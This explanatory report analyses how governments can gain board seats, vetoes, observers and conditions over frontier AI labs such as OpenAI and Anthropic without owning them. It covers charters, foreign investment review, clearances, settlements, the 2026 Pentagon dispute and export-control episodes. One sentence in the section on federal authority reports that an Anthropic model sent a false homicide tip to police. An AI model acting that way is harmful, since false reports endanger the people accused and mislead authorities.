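# Government Influence over Frontier AI Companies Without Ownership: Board Seats, Vetoes and Appointed Overseers

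## Who makes the decisions at a frontier AI company

A government can have a say in a company's decisions without owning it. It can appoint a director, hold a share that carries a veto, attach conditions to a legal approval the company needs, or place an observer or monitor inside the firm. Each of these gives the government a governance right, meaning a legal right to take part in or block the company's decisions, rather than a right to its profits. Governments have used such rights for decades in defence contractors, privatised utilities and rescued banks. Politicians and researchers now discuss using them at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

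No government owns a leading American lab outright. Private parties hold the deciding votes in all of them, including those that sell shares to the public, as Anthropic has done since November 2026. What a government would gain from a board seat or a veto depends on who holds those votes and which decisions the votes cover.

### Boards, charters and share classes

Stockholders own a corporation's shares but do not run its business. They elect a board of directors, a small group that directs the business by majority vote. In practice, the board hires a chief executive and leaves daily operations to that person and other managers. A merger or a change to the company's founding document usually needs approval from the board and then from the stockholders. The board has authority over almost everything else and can take back decisions it has delegated to management.

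A company's founding document is its charter, or certificate of incorporation, which it files with the state. The charter sets out the share classes and who elects the directors. An ordinary share carries one vote and a claim on profits, so an investor with 30% of the shares has 30% of the votes and a claim on 30% of the profits. The law lets a charter separate the two. One class can carry ten votes per share and another none, and a class can carry the right to fill particular board seats without any claim on profits. If a founder keeps a tenth of the shares at ten votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder casts 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53%.

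In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg (2026) cites these figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and to be loyal to them rather than to whoever elected the director. In an ordinary corporation, that loyalty ultimately means serving the stockholders' financial interest. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interest, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter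 names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the public benefit corporation form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. Under Delaware law, only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance the public interest with stockholders' interests. A director who neglected the public benefit would lose the seat only if the people who vote on board seats objected. Who holds those votes therefore matters more than the duty itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic each assign them very differently from an ordinary company.

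### Who elects the directors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the stakes at the time of the reorganisation as 26% for the Foundation, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for current and former employees and investors. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation alone holds special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time.

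Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an assessment by advocates who had followed the restructuring closely, describes the Foundation's right to hire directors as exclusive and its right to fire them as non-exclusive. Someone else can therefore remove a director whom the Foundation wants to keep, though only the Foundation can appoint a replacement.

A more practical weakness is that nearly all the Foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sit on the board of the company that the Foundation supervises. The two newest appointees the OpenAI Foundation has announced, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Paul Christiano took a similar position in September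 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation linked his appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, interviewed Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, who thinks the final structure protects the mission better than earlier proposals did but doubts that directors with seats on both boards can ignore the money.

OpenAI's history also shows that a clear legal right to make a decision does not guarantee that the decision will last. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the authority to do so, and nobody needed to dispute that to get him back. The staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted him out were leaving.

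Anthropic divides the election of directors between a trust and its founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; also the founders | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
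| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. A general stockholder vote fills the other three, and in that vote the founders' single share outweighs all the public's shares combined. New stock cannot dilute this share, and the founders keep it even if they give away almost all their other holdings, as Lichtenberg notes. A majority of the founders decides how the share votes, so any four of them can direct it, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split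 in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

The trust, which predates the prospectus, began with the right to fill one of five board seats, rising in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees manage it for a stated aim instead of for named beneficiaries. Anthropic wants the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. At the time of the filing, four of the five trustee positions were filled: Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the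 physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which is why Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement gambles on the character of a few individuals.

A trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, but it has a majority only when all four seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the charter in force just before the share sale, found that one of the trust's seats had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, and the charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. By leaving the seat vacant, the trustees had in effect given the casting vote to the executive whom their directors supervise.

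It is harder to establish how secure the trust itself is. The same charter gave stockholders no way to override the trust. Converting its special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and large majorities of other classes. But loops suspected that the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, included a way to dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If that reading is right, the trust's majority is safe from outside investors and from the founders alone, but not from an alliance of leadership and staff much like the one that brought Altman back in 2023.

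The other large labs have more familiar structures. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control the stockholder vote through shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta the same way. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX's board therefore sits above xAI.

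### Who decides whether to release a model

Boards meet a few times a year, far less often than labs release models. A board usually decides on a change of chief executive, a merger, a large share issue or the adoption of a safety policy. Management tends to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release, which is the decision that most concerns governments.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI confirmed the power to halt releases in a memorandum with California's attorney general.

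Once the chief executive approves a release, it goes ahead unless the committee stops it. To do so, the committee's members have to learn of the problem in time, understand it well enough to contradict the company's specialists, and accept the consequences of a delay. Stokel-Walker also distinguishes between holding a right to intervene and using it.

Anthropic's prospectus is less definite. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit mandate in it to defer to the board on such questions. The October 2024 version of the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been revised, was clearer. It left the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to proceed, they had to share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation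 with the trust.

The trust cannot vote on a release. According to loops, the pre-listing charter entitled it to advance notice of certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. To act on such a notice, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they elected. Those directors would then have to win a majority of the board and instruct the chief executive. Each step is lawful and could in principle happen within days, but nobody has yet seen the trustees try this against a founder who disagreed.

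### What governments have from outside

Governments already have some influence over these companies. The oldest arrangement is access to models for testing. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The companies signed voluntarily, and the agreements gave the institute no power to stop a model's release.

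State laws in California, New York and Illinois are binding, but under all three a company that has filed the required documents can release a model without the state's consent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. Illinois's statute goes furthest, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

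At federal level the main instrument is a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a text at the White House under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It runs to fewer than 400 words and makes four substantive points, by the count in AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies undertake to:

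- run "robust internal controls" over dangerous capabilities, including those in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- keep their models from breaking into other systems;
- engage an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work;
- set up a committee of the board to evaluate what the internal and external auditors report.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. The accord's text says its steps might later become law.

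The companies agreed to deadlines in December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment on board committees is weaker than the dated ones. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet by the end of January.

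The accord therefore leaves the people who already control a company in charge of its audit. A lab picks its own auditor, who reports to a committee of the lab's own directors. Zuckerberg's votes determine who sits on Meta's board, and a foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, who make up most of the foundation's own board. An outside auditor may still find things that management missed, and a written report is awkward for a board to ignore. But if the directors ignore it, the accord gives no public official the right to overrule them.

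The administration has sometimes spoken as if it had more authority than that. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the task force declared it "not optional" for companies to report such incidents and repair the harm. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called this a striking assertion of federal authority, only weeks after the president had endorsed a voluntary system.

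### Owning a lab and controlling it

Some researchers in AI governance distinguish owning frontier AI from controlling it. They argue that debate about a larger government role confuses the two when it jumps straight to nationalisation, in which the state takes over the company, as it often does. They expect the US government to want control over particular matters, such as cybersecurity, weapons development and Chinese access to the technology, and to care much less about commercial uses. They think it would get that control through a growing set of measures short of ownership, a process they call "soft nationalization", and would take over a lab only as a last resort.

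Some critics object that the forecast treats AI as a normal technology. The cost and legal difficulty of a takeover seem enough to prevent one today, but a government that became truly frightened of superintelligent systems might go ahead anyway, or impose so many controls that the company was private in name only. The disagreement is mostly about how alarmed officials will become, and how fast. In either case, ownership and control remain distinct, as the labs' own charters show. An investor who bought every Class A share in Anthropic could not elect one director against the founders' wishes. Altman has floated giving the US government a 5% stake in OpenAI. If that stake were ordinary stock, it would give the government a share of the profits but no power over who sits on the board.

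A governance right gives its holder a vote or a veto over company decisions that matter to the public, without requiring a share of the profits. Neither the state laws nor the September accord provides such a vote or veto. To be useful, the right must cover the decision the government wants to influence. A government-appointed director on the board of OpenAI Group would hold one vote among many, on a board that does not ordinarily decide on releases. Under OpenAI's present rules, the chief executive decides on releases, and the committee that can halt them belongs to the Foundation.

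## How a government gets a right inside a company it does not own

No general statute lets the US president put a director on a private company's board or veto its decisions. To get such a right, a government usually has to wait until the company needs something from it, such as permission for a foreign investment or the end of a lawsuit, and then make the right a condition of granting it. Congress could also create such a right by passing a law. A lab with plenty of private capital and no foreign buyer can avoid several of these routes.

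### Foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. Section 721 of the Defense Production Act lets the committee negotiate or impose conditions on a risky deal, and lets the president block the deal if the risk remains. The conditions usually go into a national security agreement, a contract between the government and the companies. In *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, Harrell (2025) lists typical terms, such as requiring the US company to keep sensitive technology or customer data in the country or to let the government vet its board members. He thinks the statute is also broad enough to allow a golden share, a special share that carries vetoes or appointment rights but little or no claim on profits. The government took one in US Steel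 in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company.

CFIUS has jurisdiction whenever a foreign investor gains control of an American business. Since a 2018 reform, a minority stake can be enough, whatever its size, if the business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The investor must also get at least one of the following:

- a seat on the board, an observer's seat, or the right to nominate someone to either;
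- access to important technical information that the company has not made public;
- a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, beyond voting its shares.

A frontier lab probably qualifies because of its data alone. People tell chatbots about their health and debts, and the rules cover companies that hold certain data of this kind on more than a million people. It is less clear whether a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, count as critical technology. That definition mostly follows the published export control lists, and a control the government imposes on one company by letter does not add to them.

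If a foreign sovereign wealth fund buys 3% of a lab's ordinary stock and gets nothing else, CFIUS has no jurisdiction. It also has none when a foreigner buys a few Anthropic shares on the stock exchange. If the lab gives the fund an observer's seat on its board, CFIUS can review the investment. It can also review a completed deal that the parties never reported, so a lab's earlier funding rounds may matter as much as its next one.

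CFIUS can impose conditions only to address a risk that, in the statute's words, "arises as a result of the covered transaction". If the government fears that a foreign fund will learn how a model works, CFIUS can restrict the fund's access or require directors the government trusts. A veto over the lab's releases to American customers would be much harder to tie to the fund's investment. The parties can also avoid the conditions by dropping the deal, as Harrell notes. Alternatively, the fund can give up its observer's seat and keep plain shares. CFIUS has no power over a lab that no foreigner is investing in.

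### Security clearances

A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency grants it under the National Industrial Security Program, which rests on an executive order and federal regulations. The process starts when the company decides to seek classified work.

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence may have to seat directors whom the Pentagon has approved. Other companies still need clearances for their most senior managers, which gives the government a say in who can hold those jobs, but they otherwise choose their own boards. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

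The government can therefore use this route with an American-owned lab, but it gives the government little influence, because the main penalty for breaking the rules is losing the clearance. A lab that earns most of its money from businesses and consumers could accept that loss if the alternative were government control over its commercial products.

### Charity supervision

State attorneys general supervise charities and can sue to protect charitable assets. A charity that wants to restructure or transfer its assets may accept conditions on its future governance to avoid a lawsuit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had this power over OpenAI because a nonprofit controlled the business. They used it in the 2025 reorganisation to obtain commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control of the company.

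Attorneys general can use this route even if a lab has no foreign money and wants nothing from Washington. Among the large labs, however, it applies only to OpenAI, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have never been charities. The attorneys general must also justify their conditions by the charity's purpose, which for OpenAI concerns the safe development of AI. They could justify fewer conditions for a charity with a narrower purpose.

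### Grants, loans and purchases of shares

A government that supplies money can attach conditions to it. Few American statutes mention shares or board seats, so officials rely on broad wording. Harrell gives two examples and an exception. The CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, authorises financial assistance and neither permits nor forbids taking equity in return. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president support production needed for national defence, and seems to be the basis for the Pentagon's deal for 15% of the mining company MP Materials. The exception is the US Development Finance Corporation, which has express authority to buy minority stakes, though Congress set it up to promote economic development around the world.

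Intel's deal in August 2025 shows that a large stake can bring a government little control. The Commerce Department had awarded Intel nearly $8 billion under the CHIPS Act, and the Pentagon another $3 billion. Intel was behind on its factories and may have been unable to meet the terms. In exchange for a 9.9% stake, the government agreed to pay sooner and release Intel from most of its obligations under the grant. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote its shares with Intel's board on most matters, so management gained a large, friendly stockholder. Harrell thinks the deal probably complies with the letter of the CHIPS Act but violates its spirit, because the government took equity when it could have insisted on factories.

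When a government buys shares in a company, it pays for a claim on profits, and its influence depends on the votes that the shares carry. A CFIUS agreement can give it a veto without paying anything, but only if a foreign investor is involved.

Neither kind of bargain works on a company that can do without the deal. The Biden administration considered asking chipmakers for equity and decided against it, partly because most of them would have refused the grants and gone on making chips in Asia. Intel agreed to give up equity later, when it was in trouble. A frontier lab that can raise private capital could also refuse. If it ran out of money and asked for a rescue, the government could demand votes and board seats, as it has done with failing banks.

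To buy a stake in a company, officials need money that Congress has appropriated and a statute that allows them to spend it. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 might also rule out majority stakes that Congress has not authorised, because it allows an agency to acquire a corporation to act as an agency only under a law.

### Settling a legal case

An agency that sues or investigates a company can settle on terms that change how the company governs itself. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, settled a privacy case against Facebook, now Meta. The order imposed a $5 billion penalty and required outside assessments of the company's privacy programme. It also required an independent privacy committee of the board, whose members chief executive Mark Zuckerberg could not dismiss on his own. Zuckerberg held a majority of the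 votes, so no ordinary stockholder could have won these terms.

A government agency can use a legal settlement to gain rights inside any lab, whoever owns it, but only if the agency has a credible claim that the lab broke the law. If a lab lied to customers about its safety tests, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception case. It could then ask for honest reporting, an outside monitor and a board committee to receive the monitor's findings. It would struggle to justify a veto over every future model, because the remedy has to be related to the violation. A company with a good defence can refuse to settle, and most settlements expire.

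### A new statute

Congress could act without a foreign investor or a lawsuit by passing a law that requires every lab above a certain size to give the government a board seat or a veto, or to admit government observers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger step, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half of the stock in the largest AI companies.

The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call (2026). Wu (2026) notes in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* that the bill covers "systemically important" companies from AI developers to semiconductor manufacturers. The American Action Forum, a policy institute that opposes the bill, points out that a company would have to pay with new shares rather than existing ones. For the public to hold half of a company with 100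 shares, the company would have to issue another 100, halving each existing stockholder's percentage.

The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund that would pay dividends to the public. Columbia Gorge News puts the payment at more than $1,000 per American each year. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and could use its votes to block decisions it found harmful to Americans. Large companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them.

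Before he introduced the bill, Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that the government would have equal representation at each company as well as votes. His office's summary, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, emphasizes the commission's voting shares.

The power of those votes would depend on the company. In an ordinary corporation, a fund with half the votes could stop anyone else from assembling a majority. At Anthropic, half the Class A stock would carry about 25% of the general stockholder vote, and the founders could still outvote it with their single share. Holders of OpenAI's ordinary stock elect no directors. A law meant to give the public control would have to override these charters or specify a new class of stock.

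Congress has not passed the bill (S. 4825 in the Senate). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. When Sanders released the text in June, Roll Call described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

A few weeks after Sanders introduced the bill, Altman met administration officials and proposed giving the government a stake in OpenAI, according to Financial Times reporting that Wu cites. A voluntary gift of 5% would avoid the fight over a compulsory tax, but it would give the government almost no control if it came on the same terms as the government's stake in Intel.

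### Consent under pressure

A government can often get by bargaining what it could not lawfully order. It buys from companies, licenses their exports and investigates them, and it can threaten to use any of these powers against a company that refuses an unrelated demand. Harrell observes that some companies may have given the government shares under duress, but they formally consented, and companies rarely sue to undo a deal they have just signed. He expects someone to sue eventually if officials regularly demand shares in return for contracts and permits. Occasional demands might never reach a court.

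In 2026, the administration pressured frontier labs by threatening to exclude a supplier, imposing an export control on two models, and asking a company to limit a release.

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not think Claude was safe for either.

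On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and the Pentagon's contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Title I of that Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence, but no court has decided whether the government could use it to force an AI company to remove safety limits from its terms. As Judge Rita Lin later pointed out, the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

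Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* describes the two formal letters that the Pentagon sent next, each under a different statute. Anthropic had to challenge the letters in separate courts, and the results so far conflict.

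In California, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March, and the government appealed. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Its models do not change once the Pentagon has deployed them, and the company cannot alter them or shut them down. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair process. She ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to end its own contracts with Anthropic lawfully.

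The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the second letter. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending, and on 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The second letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines supply chain risk more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, so the Pentagon could treat it as someone who might "manipulate" the product, even with good motives. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, because it thought the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not over the company's public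 views about AI.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the statute's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive subversion, not open enforcement of a contract. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would likewise have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from doing business with Anthropic elsewhere. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court would probably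 grant it because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon did not get the clause it wanted from Anthropic, and it never used the Defense Production Act. But it reduced its dependence on the company by moving at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models by mid-June, according to Fortune (2026). The pressure may have more effect on other suppliers, who have now seen what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures, if reinstated, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

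#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to them, including a foreign employee. The department imposed this requirement through an "is informed" letter, which applies to a named company and does not require a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented.

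The letter did not formally bar American customers, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order. Commerce authorised access for certain trusted partners and then ended the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days.

One letter took a released product off the market within hours, which Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no direct power to do. But the letter gave the government no standing role in Anthropic's later decisions, and it stopped restricting these two models when Commerce withdrew the requirement. To stop another model, officials would have to find grounds for a new order and issue it. The episode still affected the company, whose prospectus warns investors that government actions could reduce its revenue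 and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

#### The delay of GPT-5.6

Later that month two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A presidential order of 2 June had told agencies to design a system for vetting new models, but they had not finished it.

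OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a staggered release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the first release went to around 20 organisations. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that a staggered release was not its preferred approach and that the most powerful version had not reached the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework. The government's request therefore seems to explain the delay better than the company's rules do. General release followed in July, after further testing and talks with officials.

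Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that when the limits ended, a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company had never needed permission. The official is probably right about the law. But in practice the government had chosen the first customers for a commercial product and delayed its wider sale by about two weeks, without issuing an order that OpenAI could challenge in court.

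#### Pressure compared with a governance right

All three episodes involved decisions that a single government-appointed director could not have controlled. The export letter took effect in an evening, so an official who cares only about stopping one dangerous model might reasonably prefer it.

Pressure is less useful for continuous oversight. Officials have to learn about a model before they can object to it, and OpenAI chose to show them GPT-5.6 in advance. A director or observer with a right to board papers could learn of a plan earlier, if the plan went to the board. Pressure also depends on how much the company needs the government at the time and on what the people in office want. The Pentagon used it to remove safety restrictions, while the White House used it to slow a release for security reasons.

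The government could try to turn temporary pressure into a lasting right, for example by asking for an observer's seat in exchange for lifting an export control. The company's consent would make an early lawsuit less likely, but it would not give officials statutory authority they lacked. Judge Lin's ruling suggests that a company willing to sue can defeat a demand that punishes it for its views.

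The table compares these routes as they apply to a frontier lab.

| Route | Trigger | Strongest right obtainable | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFIUS review | A foreign investor gains control, a board or observer seat, technical access or a part in key decisions | Golden share or government-approved directors | No jurisdiction without a foreign investor; conditions must address the risk from that deal |
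| Security clearance | The lab wants classified work | Pentagon-approved directors if there is foreign influence; otherwise clearance of senior managers | The lab can give up classified work |
| Charity supervision | A charity restructures or transfers assets | Binding conditions on how the charity controls the company | Reaches only OpenAI among the large labs |
| Grants, loans and rescues | The lab accepts public money | Voting shares, board seats or vetoes, as the contract provides | Needs appropriated funds and a statute; a majority stake may need an act of Congress |
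| Settlement of a case | An agency has a credible claim against the lab | Monitor and a mandatory board committee | Terms must relate to the violation and usually expire |
| New statute | Congress passes a law | Seats, votes or vetoes at every lab the law covers | Constitutional challenge |
| Consent under pressure | The lab needs a contract, a licence or official goodwill | Whatever the lab agrees to | Officials may lack authority, or a court may find retaliation |

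## Directors approved by the security authorities

More government-approved directors have joined American company boards through security clearances than through any other route. The Pentagon requires such directors at some cleared companies with foreign investors, through a process called FOCI ("foreign ownership, control, or influence") mitigation. In *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, Verstein (2018) found about 400 companies under such arrangements, and he thinks their government-approved directors might make up 90% of all the government's representatives in private boardrooms.

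### Wartime origin

During both world wars, Congress let the government seize foreign-owned companies, many of them German chemical manufacturers. An official called the Alien Property Custodian had to replace their managers with loyal Americans, few of whom knew how to run a German chemical plant. At General Dyestuff, in the Second World War, the Custodian removed 80% of the board, including the president, Ernst Halbach, whom he considered a cover for the enemy. The company did badly under its new directors. The Custodian then hired Halbach back as a consultant, and he was soon running the company again and earning more than its chief executive.

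Verstein traces FOCI mitigation to this failure. In 1949 officials secretly discussed whether to place supervisors inside foreign-owned companies instead of seizing them, and by 1955 the Pentagon's rules denied clearances to companies under foreign control. Verstein argues that approved directors have had two purposes ever since: to keep secrets from foreign owners, and to learn the business in peacetime so that they could run it if the government seized it in a war. The evidence for the second purpose is thinner, consisting mainly of an archived memorandum and a few phrases in the Pentagon's security manual.

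### From a foreign investment to a changed board

A contractor starts the process by reporting its foreign ties to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) on a form called the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests. When Verstein wrote, the company had to report foreign shareholdings, foreign citizens in its management, and any single foreign source that supplied more than 5% of its revenue.

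The agency then decides whether the company is under foreign influence. The current test is in eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, part of the government's online code of regulations. A company meets it if a foreign interest could direct or decide matters in a way that might expose classified information or harm work on a classified contract. The foreign interest does not have to have used this power. It can come from shares, from a contract, or from influence over the election of a single director. The agency also considers:

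- the size of the foreign stake, and whether a foreign government holds it;
- any record of espionage or unauthorised technology transfer;
- the sensitivity of the information the company would handle;
- security agreements between the United States and the investor's country.

If the agency finds foreign influence, it negotiates a plan with the company. A company applying for its first clearance cannot get it until the agreed measures are in place. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it during the talks if it negotiates in good faith and no classified information seems to be at risk. The agency prefers standard agreements because it has few staff to police many different ones. One of its negotiators told Verstein that the "real" template was the one on his own computer, not the one on the agency's website.

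If the talks succeed, the company changes its board or accepts whatever other measures the plan contains. If they fail, it loses its eligibility for classified work. As a narrow exception, a government customer with a compelling need can ask the agency to let the company see specific information while the foreign influence remains. When CFIUS is also reviewing the investment, the two reviews run in parallel.

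Foreign influence can come from a lender or customer that a company depends on, as well as from an owner. The agency can then ask the company to change the loan, reduce its foreign income or separate the unit that does classified work, without necessarily adding anyone to the board.

### The five instruments

For foreign ownership, the agency has five standard instruments, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

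| Instrument | Foreign investor's position | Who sits on the board | Who can remove approved members | What the investor may know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | No right to a board seat and too few votes to win one | The existing directors | No approved members | Ordinary stockholder information, nothing classified |
| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, but no control | At least one outside director, plus the investor's representative and other directors | The company, with the agency's consent | Business matters through its director, nothing classified |
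| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | Usually three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two directors for the investor | The company, with the agency's consent | Business matters through its directors, nothing classified |
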